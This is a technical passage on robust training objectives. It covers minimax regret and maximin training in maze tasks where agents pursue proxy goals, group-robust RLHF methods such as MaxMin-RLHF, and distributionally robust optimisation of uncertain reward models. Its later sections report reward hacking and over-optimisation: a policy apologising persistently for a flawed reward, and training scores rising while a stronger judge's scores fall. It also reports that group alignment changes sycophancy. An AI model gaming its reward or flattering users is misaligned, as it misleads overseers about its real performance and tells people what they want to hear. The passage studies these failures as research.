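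$$\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi)\;\le\;\text{Regret}_\Lambda(\pi)+\delta\;\le\;\min_{\pi'}\text{Regret}_\Lambda(\pi')+\varepsilon+\delta\;=\;\varepsilon+\delta.$$

The last step uses the fact that some policy has zero regret on every level. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and $\delta$ is 0.05, the largest possible regret is 0.06.

Suppose the adversary never proposes a maze with the cheese outside the corner. The mouse may have a regret of 0.01 in the mazes it trains on and 0.95 in the others. Then $\delta$ is 0.94, and the bound of 0.95 is correct but useless. A developer can measure the regret on the adversary's mazes, but to know $\delta$ they would also need the worst regret that the adversary missed.

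If the policy cannot see which level it is on, some regret may be irreducible, and the bound on the shortfall becomes $\varepsilon+g$. Here $g$ is the smallest achievable worst-case regret minus the irreducible regret of the deployment distribution, and the shortfall is measured against the best policy with the same limited observations. When ordinary mazes share a level set with the two T-mazes, $g$ is 1.0 for a deployment that contains only ordinary mazes. The agent can earn at most 0.9 in those mazes, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest fixing this with a refinement like the one by Beukman and colleagues.

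### Maximin and the walled-off cheese

Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that maximin training does not necessarily discourage the proxy goal, even though its adversary chooses levels where the return is low and a mouse that ignores the cheese earns a low return.

Let $v$ be the best achievable return on the level where that return is lowest. No policy can guarantee more than $v$, so any policy that earns at least $v$ on every level satisfies maximin, whether or not it pursues the true goal. If the cheese is walled off in even one maze, $v$ is zero, and a mouse that always sits in the corner satisfies maximin.

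Maximin permits the proxy goal in the maze task only because some mazes have no solution. Cheese that is $d$ steps away earns a discounted return of $0.999^{d-1}$, and an episode lasts at most 128 steps, so any reachable cheese is worth at least 0.88. If the developer removed every unsolvable maze, a maximin policy would have to fetch the cheese on at least 88% of its runs in every remaining maze. In other tasks, solvable levels may also have low best returns, so removing the unsolvable levels might not rule out the proxy goal.

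When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents against adversaries that minimised return, unsolvable mazes made up about 80% of the stored levels for most training mixtures. By comparison, about 18% of the random generator's mazes were unsolvable when it placed the cheese in the corner. The agents trained against these adversaries performed badly even with the cheese in its usual place, probably because they rarely earned any reward to learn from. They had not learned the task, so their poor performance is not evidence that they competently pursued a proxy.

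### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three tasks on 13-by-13 grids to test the theorems. The agent always saw the whole grid, which removed the problem of irreducible regret.

| Task | True goal | Proxy goal | Usual levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
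| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

Each chest uses up one key, so a mouse can open at most three chests on either kind of level. Collecting every key is a good habit when keys are scarce, but it wastes time when there are ten keys and three chests.

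The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.00001 to 0.1 and tested the agents only on distinguishing levels. They compared domain randomisation, which draws from this mixture, with robust level replay, which trains only on stored high-regret levels, and with ACCEL, which also edits those levels. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could move walls or the mouse's starting point but could not turn a usual level into a distinguishing one.

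They estimated regret in two ways. The first, similar to MaxMC, subtracted the agent's current average return on a level from the highest return it had ever achieved there. The second replaced that highest return with the true optimal return, which a path-finding program calculated. For keys and chests, the program had to check 21,600 possible orders of collection per level.

Domain randomisation misgeneralised until distinguishing levels made up around 10% of training in the corner and key tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. In the corner task, every regret-based method generalised correctly at 1%, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact best returns was the most reliable, generalising correctly in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. As the share fell, replay with estimated best returns was generally the first regret-based method to fail.

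These failures mostly came from the agents' goals rather than a lack of competence. The agents did well on the usual levels, and on distinguishing levels, the ones that missed the cheese were good at reaching the corner or the dish.

Most of the difference comes from which levels the adversary chose. In nearly every setting, it trained the agent on distinguishing levels more often than random sampling would have. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret in mazes where the cheese is away from the corner, so the algorithm keeps and replays those mazes until the mouse learns to fetch it.

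All methods trained for the same number of steps, but the regret-based methods also ran the agent on levels just to score them, and took nearly twice as long overall. On the dish task, the researchers also trained domain randomisation for longer, for 1.5 billion steps instead of 200 million. At a distinguishing share of 0.1%, it gradually stopped misgeneralising, as one would expect if longer training lowers $\varepsilon$. At smaller shares, it still did worse than most regret-based methods did after 200 million steps.

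Results on the dish task also depended on how the network's input encoded the objects. The researchers had made the dish easier to notice by encoding its position six times and the cheese's only once. When each was encoded once, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at small shares. Extra encodings of the dish's position made domain randomisation more likely to misgeneralise but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

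None of this establishes the theorem's bound, which applies to every level. To look for exceptions, the researchers took one trained mouse from each setting in the corner task and tested it with the cheese in 122 different positions in the same maze. Mice trained with the better methods reached the cheese in more positions, but some still failed to reach it in others.

### Why ACCEL failed with keys and chests

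ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation on keys and chests when it used estimated best returns. The estimate is based on the agent's own past returns, and an agent that hoards keys rarely gets a high return by luck on a level with few chests.

Suppose the agent always opens one of three chests before time runs out, for a return of about 0.9, when the best possible return is about 2.9. Its best return so far equals its average, so its estimated regret is zero, but its true regret is about 2. On a usual level with ten chests, it may open one chest on some runs and three on others, which makes its estimated regret high. The adversary then chooses the usual level, where the agent has less to learn about its goal.

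In experiments on this task, the adversary using these estimates did not select distinguishing levels disproportionately often. ACCEL seems to have done worse than replay because editing lets it fill its store with variations on levels that the estimate wrongly scores highly. The same algorithm succeeded when it used exact best returns. In terms of the theorem, the estimates made $\delta$ large even though the adversary had access to the distinguishing levels.

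### Can the adversary reach the rare levels?

If the random generator never moves the cheese, replay cannot help, and neither can ACCEL when its edits leave the cheese where it is.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested other kinds of edit. ACCEL prevented misgeneralisation, with either estimate of regret, when edits could move the cheese anywhere or change which objects were scarce, even if the original training distribution contained no distinguishing levels. It did worse with edits that redrew the cheese's position at its original frequencies, usually returning it to the corner, than with edits that left the cheese alone. The redrawing kept destroying the rare levels ACCEL had found.

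The success at a share of zero is encouraging, but the researchers knew which feature mattered when they wrote the edits. The theorem applies even if the developer does not know the proxy goal, though it requires the level set to include situations where that goal fails. This is difficult to ensure for a proxy nobody has thought of.

A less targeted set of levels can still help. In another experiment, the cheese in distinguishing levels was always within a small region around the corner, but in the test it could be anywhere in the maze. Some regret-based agents learned to find it throughout the maze. Agents trained with domain randomisation did poorly whatever the size of the region.

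A more capable level designer might widen the search. In *COvolve* (2026), language models write both the environments and the policies, which compete in a zero-sum game. If the payoff is the policy's return, the objective is maximin and the method needs some safeguard against unsolvable environments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that advances in AI should also produce better regret-maximising adversaries. Those advances could plausibly improve the search, but the key task shows that a more flexible adversary can do worse when its estimate of regret is wrong.

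If no level available before deployment separates the two goals, regret cannot separate them either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this situation goal-environment ambiguity. A policy that pursues the proxy then has zero regret on every available level. The theorem's guarantee still holds, but the developer learns nothing from it about what the policy will do elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention one alternative, in which the agent recognises unfamiliar situations and asks an expert for help.

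### Errors in the reward on rare levels

Minimax regret also requires the reward to be correct on the distinguishing levels. In the mazes it is correct by construction, but developers often write a reward with ordinary situations in mind and check it least carefully in unusual ones.

The process by which regret-based training corrects a rare misunderstanding of the goal can also amplify a rare error in the reward. Suppose a bug also gives the mouse a reward of 1 for touching a yellow tile found in one maze in 10,000. Under domain randomisation, exploiting the bug adds at most 0.0001 to the average return, so the mouse may never learn to do it. But a mouse that goes straight to the cheese has a regret of about 1 in mazes with the tile, so a regret-maximising adversary selects those mazes and trains the mouse to touch the tile.

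Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain on rare levels. Without such a change, their theorem's guarantee applies to the reward function as written, including any mistakes in it.

### How much harm fits within ε

A policy can satisfy the regret bound and still pursue the proxy wherever doing so loses little return. Suppose the cheese is 10 steps away, and visiting the corner first makes the trip 30 steps. The direct route earns about 0.991 and the detour about 0.971. With $\varepsilon=0.02$, the bound allows the mouse to visit the corner first every time. The detour is harmless in a maze, but the developer would learn little about the mouse's goal from its good score.

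Whether a loss below $\varepsilon$ is tolerable depends on what the reward scale covers. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that shortfall from the optimum cannot separate a slightly disappointing result from a catastrophe, and list Abdel Sadek and colleagues among those who measure performance this way. They propose two other reference points. The baseline value $V^\varnothing$ is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value $V^\perp$ is the expected return of a simple course of events unrelated to what people want, such as a world in a random arrangement. A result $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic, for $\eta$ between 0 and 1, if

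$$V\le V^\varnothing-\eta\,(V^\varnothing-V^\perp).$$

At $\eta=1$, the agent has undone all the benefits that separate the baseline from an arbitrary world.

If the best policy does at least as well as having no agent, a policy with regret at most $\varepsilon$ earns at least $V^\varnothing-\varepsilon$. Under this definition, its result therefore cannot be $\eta$-catastrophic whenever $\varepsilon<\eta\,(V^\varnothing-V^\perp)$.

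The condition can fail even when the tolerance looks small. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, the best policy earns 1, the baseline is 0.995 and the orthogonal value is 0.99. A tolerance of 0.01 then allows the agent to destroy everything of value. Such a scale could arise if a return of 0 represented what a capable, malicious agent would achieve. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a Minecraft player who fears spiders. Losing a carefully built city would be a catastrophe for this player, but a city of giant spider-shaped buildings would be far worse.

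Their definition can also miss rare disasters. It uses expected return, averaged over the designer's uncertainty about the environment and the reward, so a disaster on one level in a million may not make overall performance catastrophic. A developer worried about such a level would have to apply the test to it separately. The theorem's bound holds for each level, so $\varepsilon$ would then have to be smaller than the smallest drop in return that would be catastrophic on any level.

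## Groups of people with different preferences

In the maze tasks, one reward defined success on every level, but people who judge a language model's answers often disagree about what a good answer is. Worst-case training can treat groups of people, or kinds of data, as the levels and try to improve results for the group with the worst results. Each group then has its own reward, which is a different problem from being unsure about one shared reward.

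Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see two responses to a prompt and choose the better one. A reward model learns to score responses so that the scores predict these choices, and the language model then learns to produce responses with high scores. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, an annotator prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

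$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

### How pooling neglects a minority

Suppose 80% of annotators choose response A over B nine times in ten, and the other 20% choose B nine times in ten. In the pooled data, A wins $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=74\%$ of comparisons. A single reward model fits this by scoring A about 1.05 higher than B. This gap matches neither group's preferences, and a language model that maximises the score always gives response A.

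Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that the pooled reward model fits the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by how much data each group supplies. If there are two groups and the minority's share is $\eta$, it follows that

$$|p_{\text{min}}-p_{\text{pooled}}|=(1-\eta)\,|p_{\text{min}}-p_{\text{maj}}|.$$

In the example, the groups' probabilities differ by 0.8, so the pooled model is off by 0.64 for the minority and 0.16 for the majority. More data of the same kind would not reduce these errors.

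Their impossibility result extends this to any number of groups and to the language model itself. For a reward that is linear in fixed features, with parameters $\phi$, they show that

$$\|\phi_{\text{pooled}}-\phi_u\|\ge\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}.$$

Here $D$ bounds the size of the features, and $\epsilon$ is how much further group $u$ lies from some reference group than any other group does. With two groups, $\epsilon$ is their disagreement. If no group stands out in this way, $\epsilon$ is not positive and the bound is vacuous. The error in the reward in turn gives a lower bound on the "alignment gap", which is the value group $u$ would get from a policy trained for it alone minus the value it gets from the pooled policy.

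The alignment gap is the group's regret. When groups want opposite things, any single policy that cannot tell who is asking will leave some regret, as an agent does in the two T-mazes. So although the theorem proves that pooling serves a minority with distinctive preferences poorly, it does not prove that training a single policy another way would eliminate the gap.

Pooling does not reliably maximise average reward either. Suppose 80% of people prefer A by 1 unit of reward and 20% prefer B by 6 units. B's average reward is 0.4 units higher. But people who prefer A by 1 unit choose it 73% of the time, while a 6-unit preference for B can only raise its share of choices to almost 100%, so A wins 59% of the pooled comparisons. *MixDPO* (2026) warns that common but weak preferences can outweigh rare but strong ones. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), no method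 can learn the average reward from anonymous pooled comparisons.

### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues' method first infers the groups. The developer chooses how many there are and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm then repeats two steps:

1. Assign each annotator to the reward model under which all of that person's choices are most probable.
2. Refit each reward model to the choices of the annotators assigned to it.

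When the assignments settle, the language model trains on the objective

$$\max_\pi\min_u\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(y)\big]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the last term penalises the policy for moving far from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. At each step the algorithm estimates every group's average reward, finds the group with the lowest, and updates the policy to raise that group's reward.

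Maximin compares scores from separate reward models to find the worst-off group, but pairwise choices do not fix a reward model's zero point. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that these choices depend only on differences in reward. Suppose group 1's model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 0, while group 2's gives A 0 and B 1. Ignoring the penalty, the maximin policy answers A a third of the time. Adding 5 to both of group 2's scores changes none of its predicted choices, but maximin now always answers A because group 1 always has the lower score. Minimax regret answers A two thirds of the time in both cases, because the added constant cancels out of group 2's regret. A developer who uses maximin therefore has to decide what a score of zero means for each group.

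In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the preference data favoured film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% favoured short ones. The model trained on a single reward wrote positive reviews but did not keep them short. The model trained with the maximin objective wrote reviews that were both positive and short, which was possible because the two preferences do not conflict.

The larger experiments used Tulu2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 simulated the annotators. The next table shows the accuracy of a single reward model as one group came to dominate the training data. The last column is calculated from the other two as an average weighted by each group's share of the training users.

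| Majority to minority | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

At a 10:1 ratio, the model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than a coin flip would. A developer who tested it on users in the same proportions would measure 68.9% accuracy, slightly higher than with balanced data.

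Chakraborty and colleagues then trained language models for three pairs of groups. They measured how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained models' answers over those of the original Tulu2-7B.

| Training | Pair 1, majority | Pair 1, minority | Pair 2, majority | Pair 2, minority | Pair 3, majority | Pair 3, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% | 54.5% | 56.0% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
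| One reward, 1:1 data | 56.0% | 52.0% | 53.7% | 54.0% | 55.9% | 52.6% |
| One reward, 10:1 data | 55.1% | 45.1% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 56.0% | 45.0% |

Maximin did much better for the minority than a single reward trained on 10:1 data, without visibly worse results for the majority. However, the method inferred its groups from evenly split users, so the 1:1 row is the closer comparison. In that row, the second group gains between 2 and 8 percentage points. The test had only 50 prompts, so if each counts once, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

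The algorithm sorted every user into the right group by its fourth iteration. The case was favourable because there were two groups, their number was known in advance, and the simulated annotators followed written instructions. Real disagreement is harder to interpret. If A wins half of all comparisons with B, everyone may be indifferent and forced to pick something, or half the population may always want A and the other half B. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies this ambiguity. Repeated choices by the same person help to resolve it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports an argument by Chidambaram and colleagues that two-way choices alone may not be enough to separate hidden groups, and that annotators should rank three responses or give similarly detailed feedback.

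### Telling the model which group is asking

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid the inference problem by assuming that the developer knows each annotator's group. They include the group in the prompt, so the policy can respond differently to each group. Opposite preferences between two groups then need not make some regret unavoidable. The remaining risk is that training neglects groups with little data or with preferences that are hard to learn.

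Their method builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, let $h_\pi$ be how much training has raised the log-probability of $y_w$ minus how much it has raised that of $y_l$. The group-robust objective is

$$\min_\pi\max_g\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}_g}\big[-\log\sigma(\beta h_\pi)\big],$$

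where $\mathcal{D}_g$ is the data from group $g$. In practice the algorithm gives each group a weight and multiplies the weight by an exponential of the group's loss after each step. With a step size of 1 and constant losses of 0.7 and 0.5, two equal weights become 0.55 and 0.45 after one step, and 0.88 and 0.12 after ten. A correction for group size stops large groups from accumulating weight merely because they appear more often.

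Ramesh and colleagues prove that the average of the policies produced over $T$ steps has a worst-group loss within order $1/\sqrt T$ of the best achievable. The proof requires a convex loss, which they get by training only the last layer of the network, so it does not cover ordinary fine-tuning of a whole language model.

Ramesh and colleagues tested a version of their method with a squared loss on Gemma-2B, using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Compared with the same method without group weights, it lowered the worst group's loss, raised the worst group's accuracy, and narrowed the differences between countries. The weights shifted towards the two groups with the lowest accuracy before preference training. They acknowledge that the method offers little advantage when groups are balanced and equally difficult, and that the worst-case objective can reduce average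 performance.

### Difficulty as the group

The groups can also consist of problems instead of people. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, sorted about 14,000 reasoning problems into bins by the model's recent success rate and gave more weight to bins with high loss. They trained Qwen3 models this way and measured the share of problems each solved at least once in eight attempts. Compared with uniform weighting, this share rose by 9.74% in relative terms for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 13.13% for the 4-billion one and 8.96% for the 8-billion one.

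These are gains in average performance and do not show how the worst group fared. A worst-bin score would also be hard to interpret. The lowest bin holds problems with an estimated success rate below 10%, so its success rate stays low however good the model becomes, and training can only move problems out of it. The loss that sets the weights does not measure the error rate either, because Panaganti and colleagues compare each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem, and these differences sum to zero on easy and hard problems alike. Just after a model has produced its attempts, only the penalty for moving away from the original model can make the loss differ between bins. The results support adaptive weighting as a training method but do not establish a minimum level of performance on any fixed set of problems.

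### A network that has fitted everything

All these methods reweight groups by their loss on the training data. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) shows how this can fail in image and text classification. A large network can classify nearly every training example correctly. The average and maximum group losses are then both close to zero, so the adversary has no high-loss group to choose.

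One of their tasks was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training examples were blond men. The next table gives accuracy on the worst group in the test data for this task and two others. The other two were to tell whether a bird is a waterbird when the background may be misleading, and to judge whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another.

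| Task | Training | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | To convergence | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Hair | Strong weight penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Hair | Stopped early | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Birds | To convergence | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Birds | Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Birds | Stopped early | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Sentences | To convergence | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Sentences | Stopped early | 66.0% | 77.7% |

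When the network was trained to convergence, the worst-group objective helped on the bird task but made almost no difference on the sentence task and none on the hair task. It became much more effective when a penalty on large weights or early stopping kept the network from fitting all the training data. The network then had to be less accurate on some group, and the objective determined which one. Early stopping with the worst-group objective gave an average accuracy 1 to 3 points lower than the average objective did.

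The bound therefore covers training loss. A group's loss on new data equals its training loss plus a generalisation gap, which is usually largest for the smallest group. On the bird task with a strong weight penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test for the smallest group, which had 56 examples, and by 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues suggest adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ examples, so that training gives more weight to groups likely to do worse on new data.

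A large enough network can also memorise all the labels in preference data if each pair of responses has one label. Contradictory labels on the same prompt and responses keep the loss above zero. Overfitting is less of a concern when there are few parameters to fit. For example, *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses votes from public leaderboards to choose a mixture of existing language models. On one leaderboard, making the mixture robust to changes in group weights cut the gap between training and held-out win rates from about 6% to 2%.

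### An adversary that reweights individuals

Letting the adversary reweight individual examples doesn't require knowing the groups, but it can achieve nothing. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) proves this for an adversary that can choose any weights within a certain statistical distance of the original data, when loss is the share of wrong answers. As long as the worst-case loss stays below 100%, ranking classifiers by it gives the same order as ranking them by average loss.

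Suppose the adversary can at most double any example's weight. One classifier misclassifies everyone in a minority group that makes up 10% of the data, and no one else. Another misclassifies 12% of every group. Doubling the weight of the errors gives worst-case losses of 20% and 24%, so the classifier that fails the whole minority scores better on the robust objective, as it does on average loss. Every error counts the same, so the worst-case loss depends only on the number of errors.

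Training normally minimizes a smoother loss instead of the error count. Hu and colleagues show that, for a binary classifier, the robust objective then amounts to average training with a steeper loss. The target is still the classifier that is best on the original data, but outliers distort the result more easily.

This equivalence disappears when the adversary must reweight whole groups, because the objective then uses the developer's knowledge of which examples belong together. In the example, worst-group loss is 100% for the classifier that fails the minority and 12% for the other. In an experiment on the "adult" dataset, Hu and colleagues grouped examples by their correct label. Under the worst allowed shift in group proportions, estimated error was 30.4% for both average training and example reweighting, but 19.1% for group reweighting. Group reweighting also raised ordinary error from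 15.3% to 18.7%.

### Annotators who disagree among themselves

The lowest achievable loss also differs between groups. If annotators in a group make the same choice 80% of the time on a typical comparison, the logarithmic loss that reward models and DPO use cannot fall below about 0.50, even for a model that predicts the 80% exactly. If they make the same choice 98% of the time, the minimum is about 0.10. Suppose the minimum is 0.50 for group 1 and 0.10 for group 2, and a developer must choose between two policies.

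| Policy | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Largest loss | Regret, group 1 | Regret, group 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Y | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Policy X minimises worst-case loss, while policy Y minimises worst-case regret. X is the best possible policy for group 1 and a poor one for group 2, but group 2's shortfall doesn't affect the worst-case loss because group 2's loss is still lower than group 1's. An adversary that weights groups by loss would keep giving group 1 more weight under X, although the model has nothing left to learn there. The same problem occurs when a maximin adversary builds unsolvable mazes.

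Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, make this argument for supervised learning in general. In their example, one source of data always produces 0.1 and another produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. A model must predict both with one number, either 0.3 or 0.6, and its loss is the squared error. Minimax loss picks 0.6, because the noisy source has the higher loss under either prediction and 0.6 fits it better. Minimax regret picks 0.3, whose largest regret is 0.03, compared with 0.21 for 0.6. They also prove that a model trained on samples to minimise the largest regret comes close to the lowest achievable largest regret. The gap shrinks as the data grows and is larger when some group is rare in the data.

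Minimax regret is not always a better choice than minimax loss. Agarwal and Zhang describe three models whose losses on two groups are (0, 1), (0.5, 0.9) and (slightly over 0.5, 0.4). Minimax regret picks the second model and minimax loss picks the third, which they consider arguably right because it is far better than the second for group 2 and hardly worse for group 1. This is another case of menu dependence, since minimax regret would also pick the third model if the first were not available. This problem can arise in practice if a model overfits one group and makes that group's lowest achievable loss look lower than it is. In the extreme case, a network that can memorise each group has an estimated lowest achievable loss of zero for every group, so regret on the training data is the same as loss.

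Whether a noisy group should get extra weight also depends on whether its disagreement reflects error or an equally valid preference. Shi and colleagues treat annotators as imperfect sources of information about one ideal preference, so their method limits the influence of deviations from it. MaxMin-RLHF treats groups' preferences as equally valid and may give the most unusual group the most weight. Developers have to choose between these views because they cannot tell from the comparisons which is right.

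Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give each group a separate guarantee. Their benchmark for a group is the fixed mixture of responses that would give its members the highest average benefit. "Distortion" is that benefit divided by the average benefit the group gets from the trained policy, so a distortion of 1 means the policy matches the benchmark. The policy takes a user's group memberships as input, and groups may overlap. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees and one simulated comparison per person, average distortion for the worst group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that ignored groups.

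Their guarantee weakens with disagreement inside a group. Let $\beta$ measure how reliably people choose the response that benefits them more. With unlimited data, the bound on distortion approaches

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^\beta+1}{e^\beta-1},$$

which is about 1.08 at $\beta=1$ and 2.53 at $\beta=5$. Very consistent choices make the bound worse because they reveal less about how strongly people feel. No algorithm can improve on this factor in the worst case. But if nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response and the policy is free to give it, distortion approaches 1 whatever $\beta$ is. With limited data, the main error term grows as $1/\sqrt{p}$ for a group that makes up a share $p$ of users. It is about seven times as large for a 1% group as for a 50% group.

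### What a worst-group bound covers

As with levels, a bound on every named group's average loss on new data also holds for any mixture of those groups. It therefore still holds if a minority grows from 5% of users to 60%, as long as the people and prompts within each group stay the same.

The bound limits a group's average loss, so individual members can still have high losses. If losses range from 0 to 1, an average of 0.1 allows a tenth of the members to have a loss of 1. In Ramesh and colleagues' survey data, the preferred response was the most popular answer in each country, so the second most popular answer counted as wrong even for people who favoured it. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) finds that methods such as DPO often favour the majority within a group too.

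A guarantee for listed groups does not cover unlisted ones, including overlaps between listed groups. If women and people over 65 each have an average loss of 0.1, and women over 65 make up a tenth of each group, their average loss could be 1 if everyone else in those groups had zero loss. Listing every combination of $K$ overlapping groups can require $2^K$ groups, each with less data. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) models the observed groups as samples from a larger population of groups. Extending results from listed groups to others requires some assumption of this kind.

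Averaging can also hide failures on rare prompts. *APPA* (2026), a method for training on several groups' preferences, averages each group's score over all test questions and reports the lowest group average as the minimum score. Failing every group completely on one question in a thousand would lower an otherwise perfect score by only 0.001. To protect against that failure, the developer would have to treat that kind of question as its own group.

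Training for groups can also change behaviour that the loss does not measure. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) tested 156 combinations of base model, target group and training method on prompts that did not mention the user's identity. Aligning a model with a group changed how sycophantic it was, meaning how readily it told users what they wanted to hear, and the changes differed between groups.

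## An uncertain reward model: worst-case value against worst-case regret

Training for the worst-off group treats each group's reward model as correct. But a reward model is estimated from a limited number of human comparisons, so it can be wrong even when everyone agrees on what a good response is. To guard against that, a developer can define the uncertainty set as the reward functions close to the learned one. The adversary then chooses which reward function in the set represents what people really want.

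### Reward over-optimisation

A reward model with small errors can still lead a policy trained on it to produce bad responses. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible responses. The reward model correctly gives 999 of them a score of 0.5, but it gives a score of 2 to one worthless response that should score 0. Its average error is only 0.002, yet a policy that maximises the score will always produce the worthless response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that optimisation concentrates on responses that the reward model overrates, which may have been rare or absent in its training data.

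*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy began to apologise persistently, and training collapsed.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tracked the process over time. An 8-billion-parameter model was trained on medical questions, with a language model judge checking its answers against lists of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge graded answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The stronger judge can be wrong too, but a constant bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the other rose. Leo Gao and colleagues had measured the same pattern for learned reward models in 2023.

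According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), over-optimisation also occurs in methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO, and when a developer picks the highest-scoring of several responses. Retraining the reward model on new feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

The usual defence is to penalise the policy for moving far from the original model. This limits the damage, but it also limits real improvement, and the policy still maximises the same flawed score.

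### Pessimism about value or about regret

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compare two objectives that allow for errors in the reward model itself. For a single prompt, number the possible responses from 1 to $n$. Let $\hat r_i$ be the estimated reward of response $i$ and $\pi_i$ the probability that the policy gives it. The uncertainty set contains every reward function $r$ whose errors add up to at most a budget $\delta$:

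$$\sum_{i=1}^n |r_i-\hat r_i|\le\delta.$$

The original formulation uses probability distributions over reward functions, and the "Wasserstein" in the title is a distance between such distributions. But a policy's expected reward depends only on each response's average reward, so the problem reduces to this simpler set.

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is the maximin objective for this set, and distributionally robust regret optimisation (DRRO) is the minimax regret objective:

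$$\text{DRO: }\max_\pi\min_r\sum_i\pi_i r_i,\qquad \text{DRRO: }\min_\pi\max_r\Big[\max_i r_i-\sum_j\pi_j r_j\Big].$$

If the policy's probabilities could be set independently for each prompt, the full problem would split exactly into one such problem per prompt. A real language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so it can only approximate the separate solutions.

### Solving one prompt

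Under DRO, the adversary lowers the policy's value most by using its whole budget $\delta$ to reduce the reward of the policy's most probable response. The worst-case value is therefore the estimated value minus $\delta\max_i\pi_i$.

Under DRRO, the adversary wants some response $i$ to look much better than the policy. Raising $r_i$ by one unit widens the gap by $1-\pi_i$, because the policy also benefits whenever it gives response $i$. Lowering the reward of another response $j$ by one unit widens the gap by only $\pi_j$, which is never more than $1-\pi_i$. So the adversary can spend everything on raising one response, and the largest regret is

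$$\max_i\big[\hat r_i+\delta(1-\pi_i)\big]-\sum_j\pi_j\hat r_j.$$

The greatest threat comes from a response with a high estimated reward and a low probability. To reduce it, the policy must keep $\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i$ at or below a common threshold $t$ for every response, which requires $\pi_i\ge(\hat r_i-t)/\delta$. The policy loses the least estimated reward by giving each lower-ranked response exactly this minimum, or zero if the minimum is negative, and the rest to the top response. A lower threshold reduces the threat but moves probability to responses with lower estimated rewards. Wang and colleagues derive the optimal threshold.

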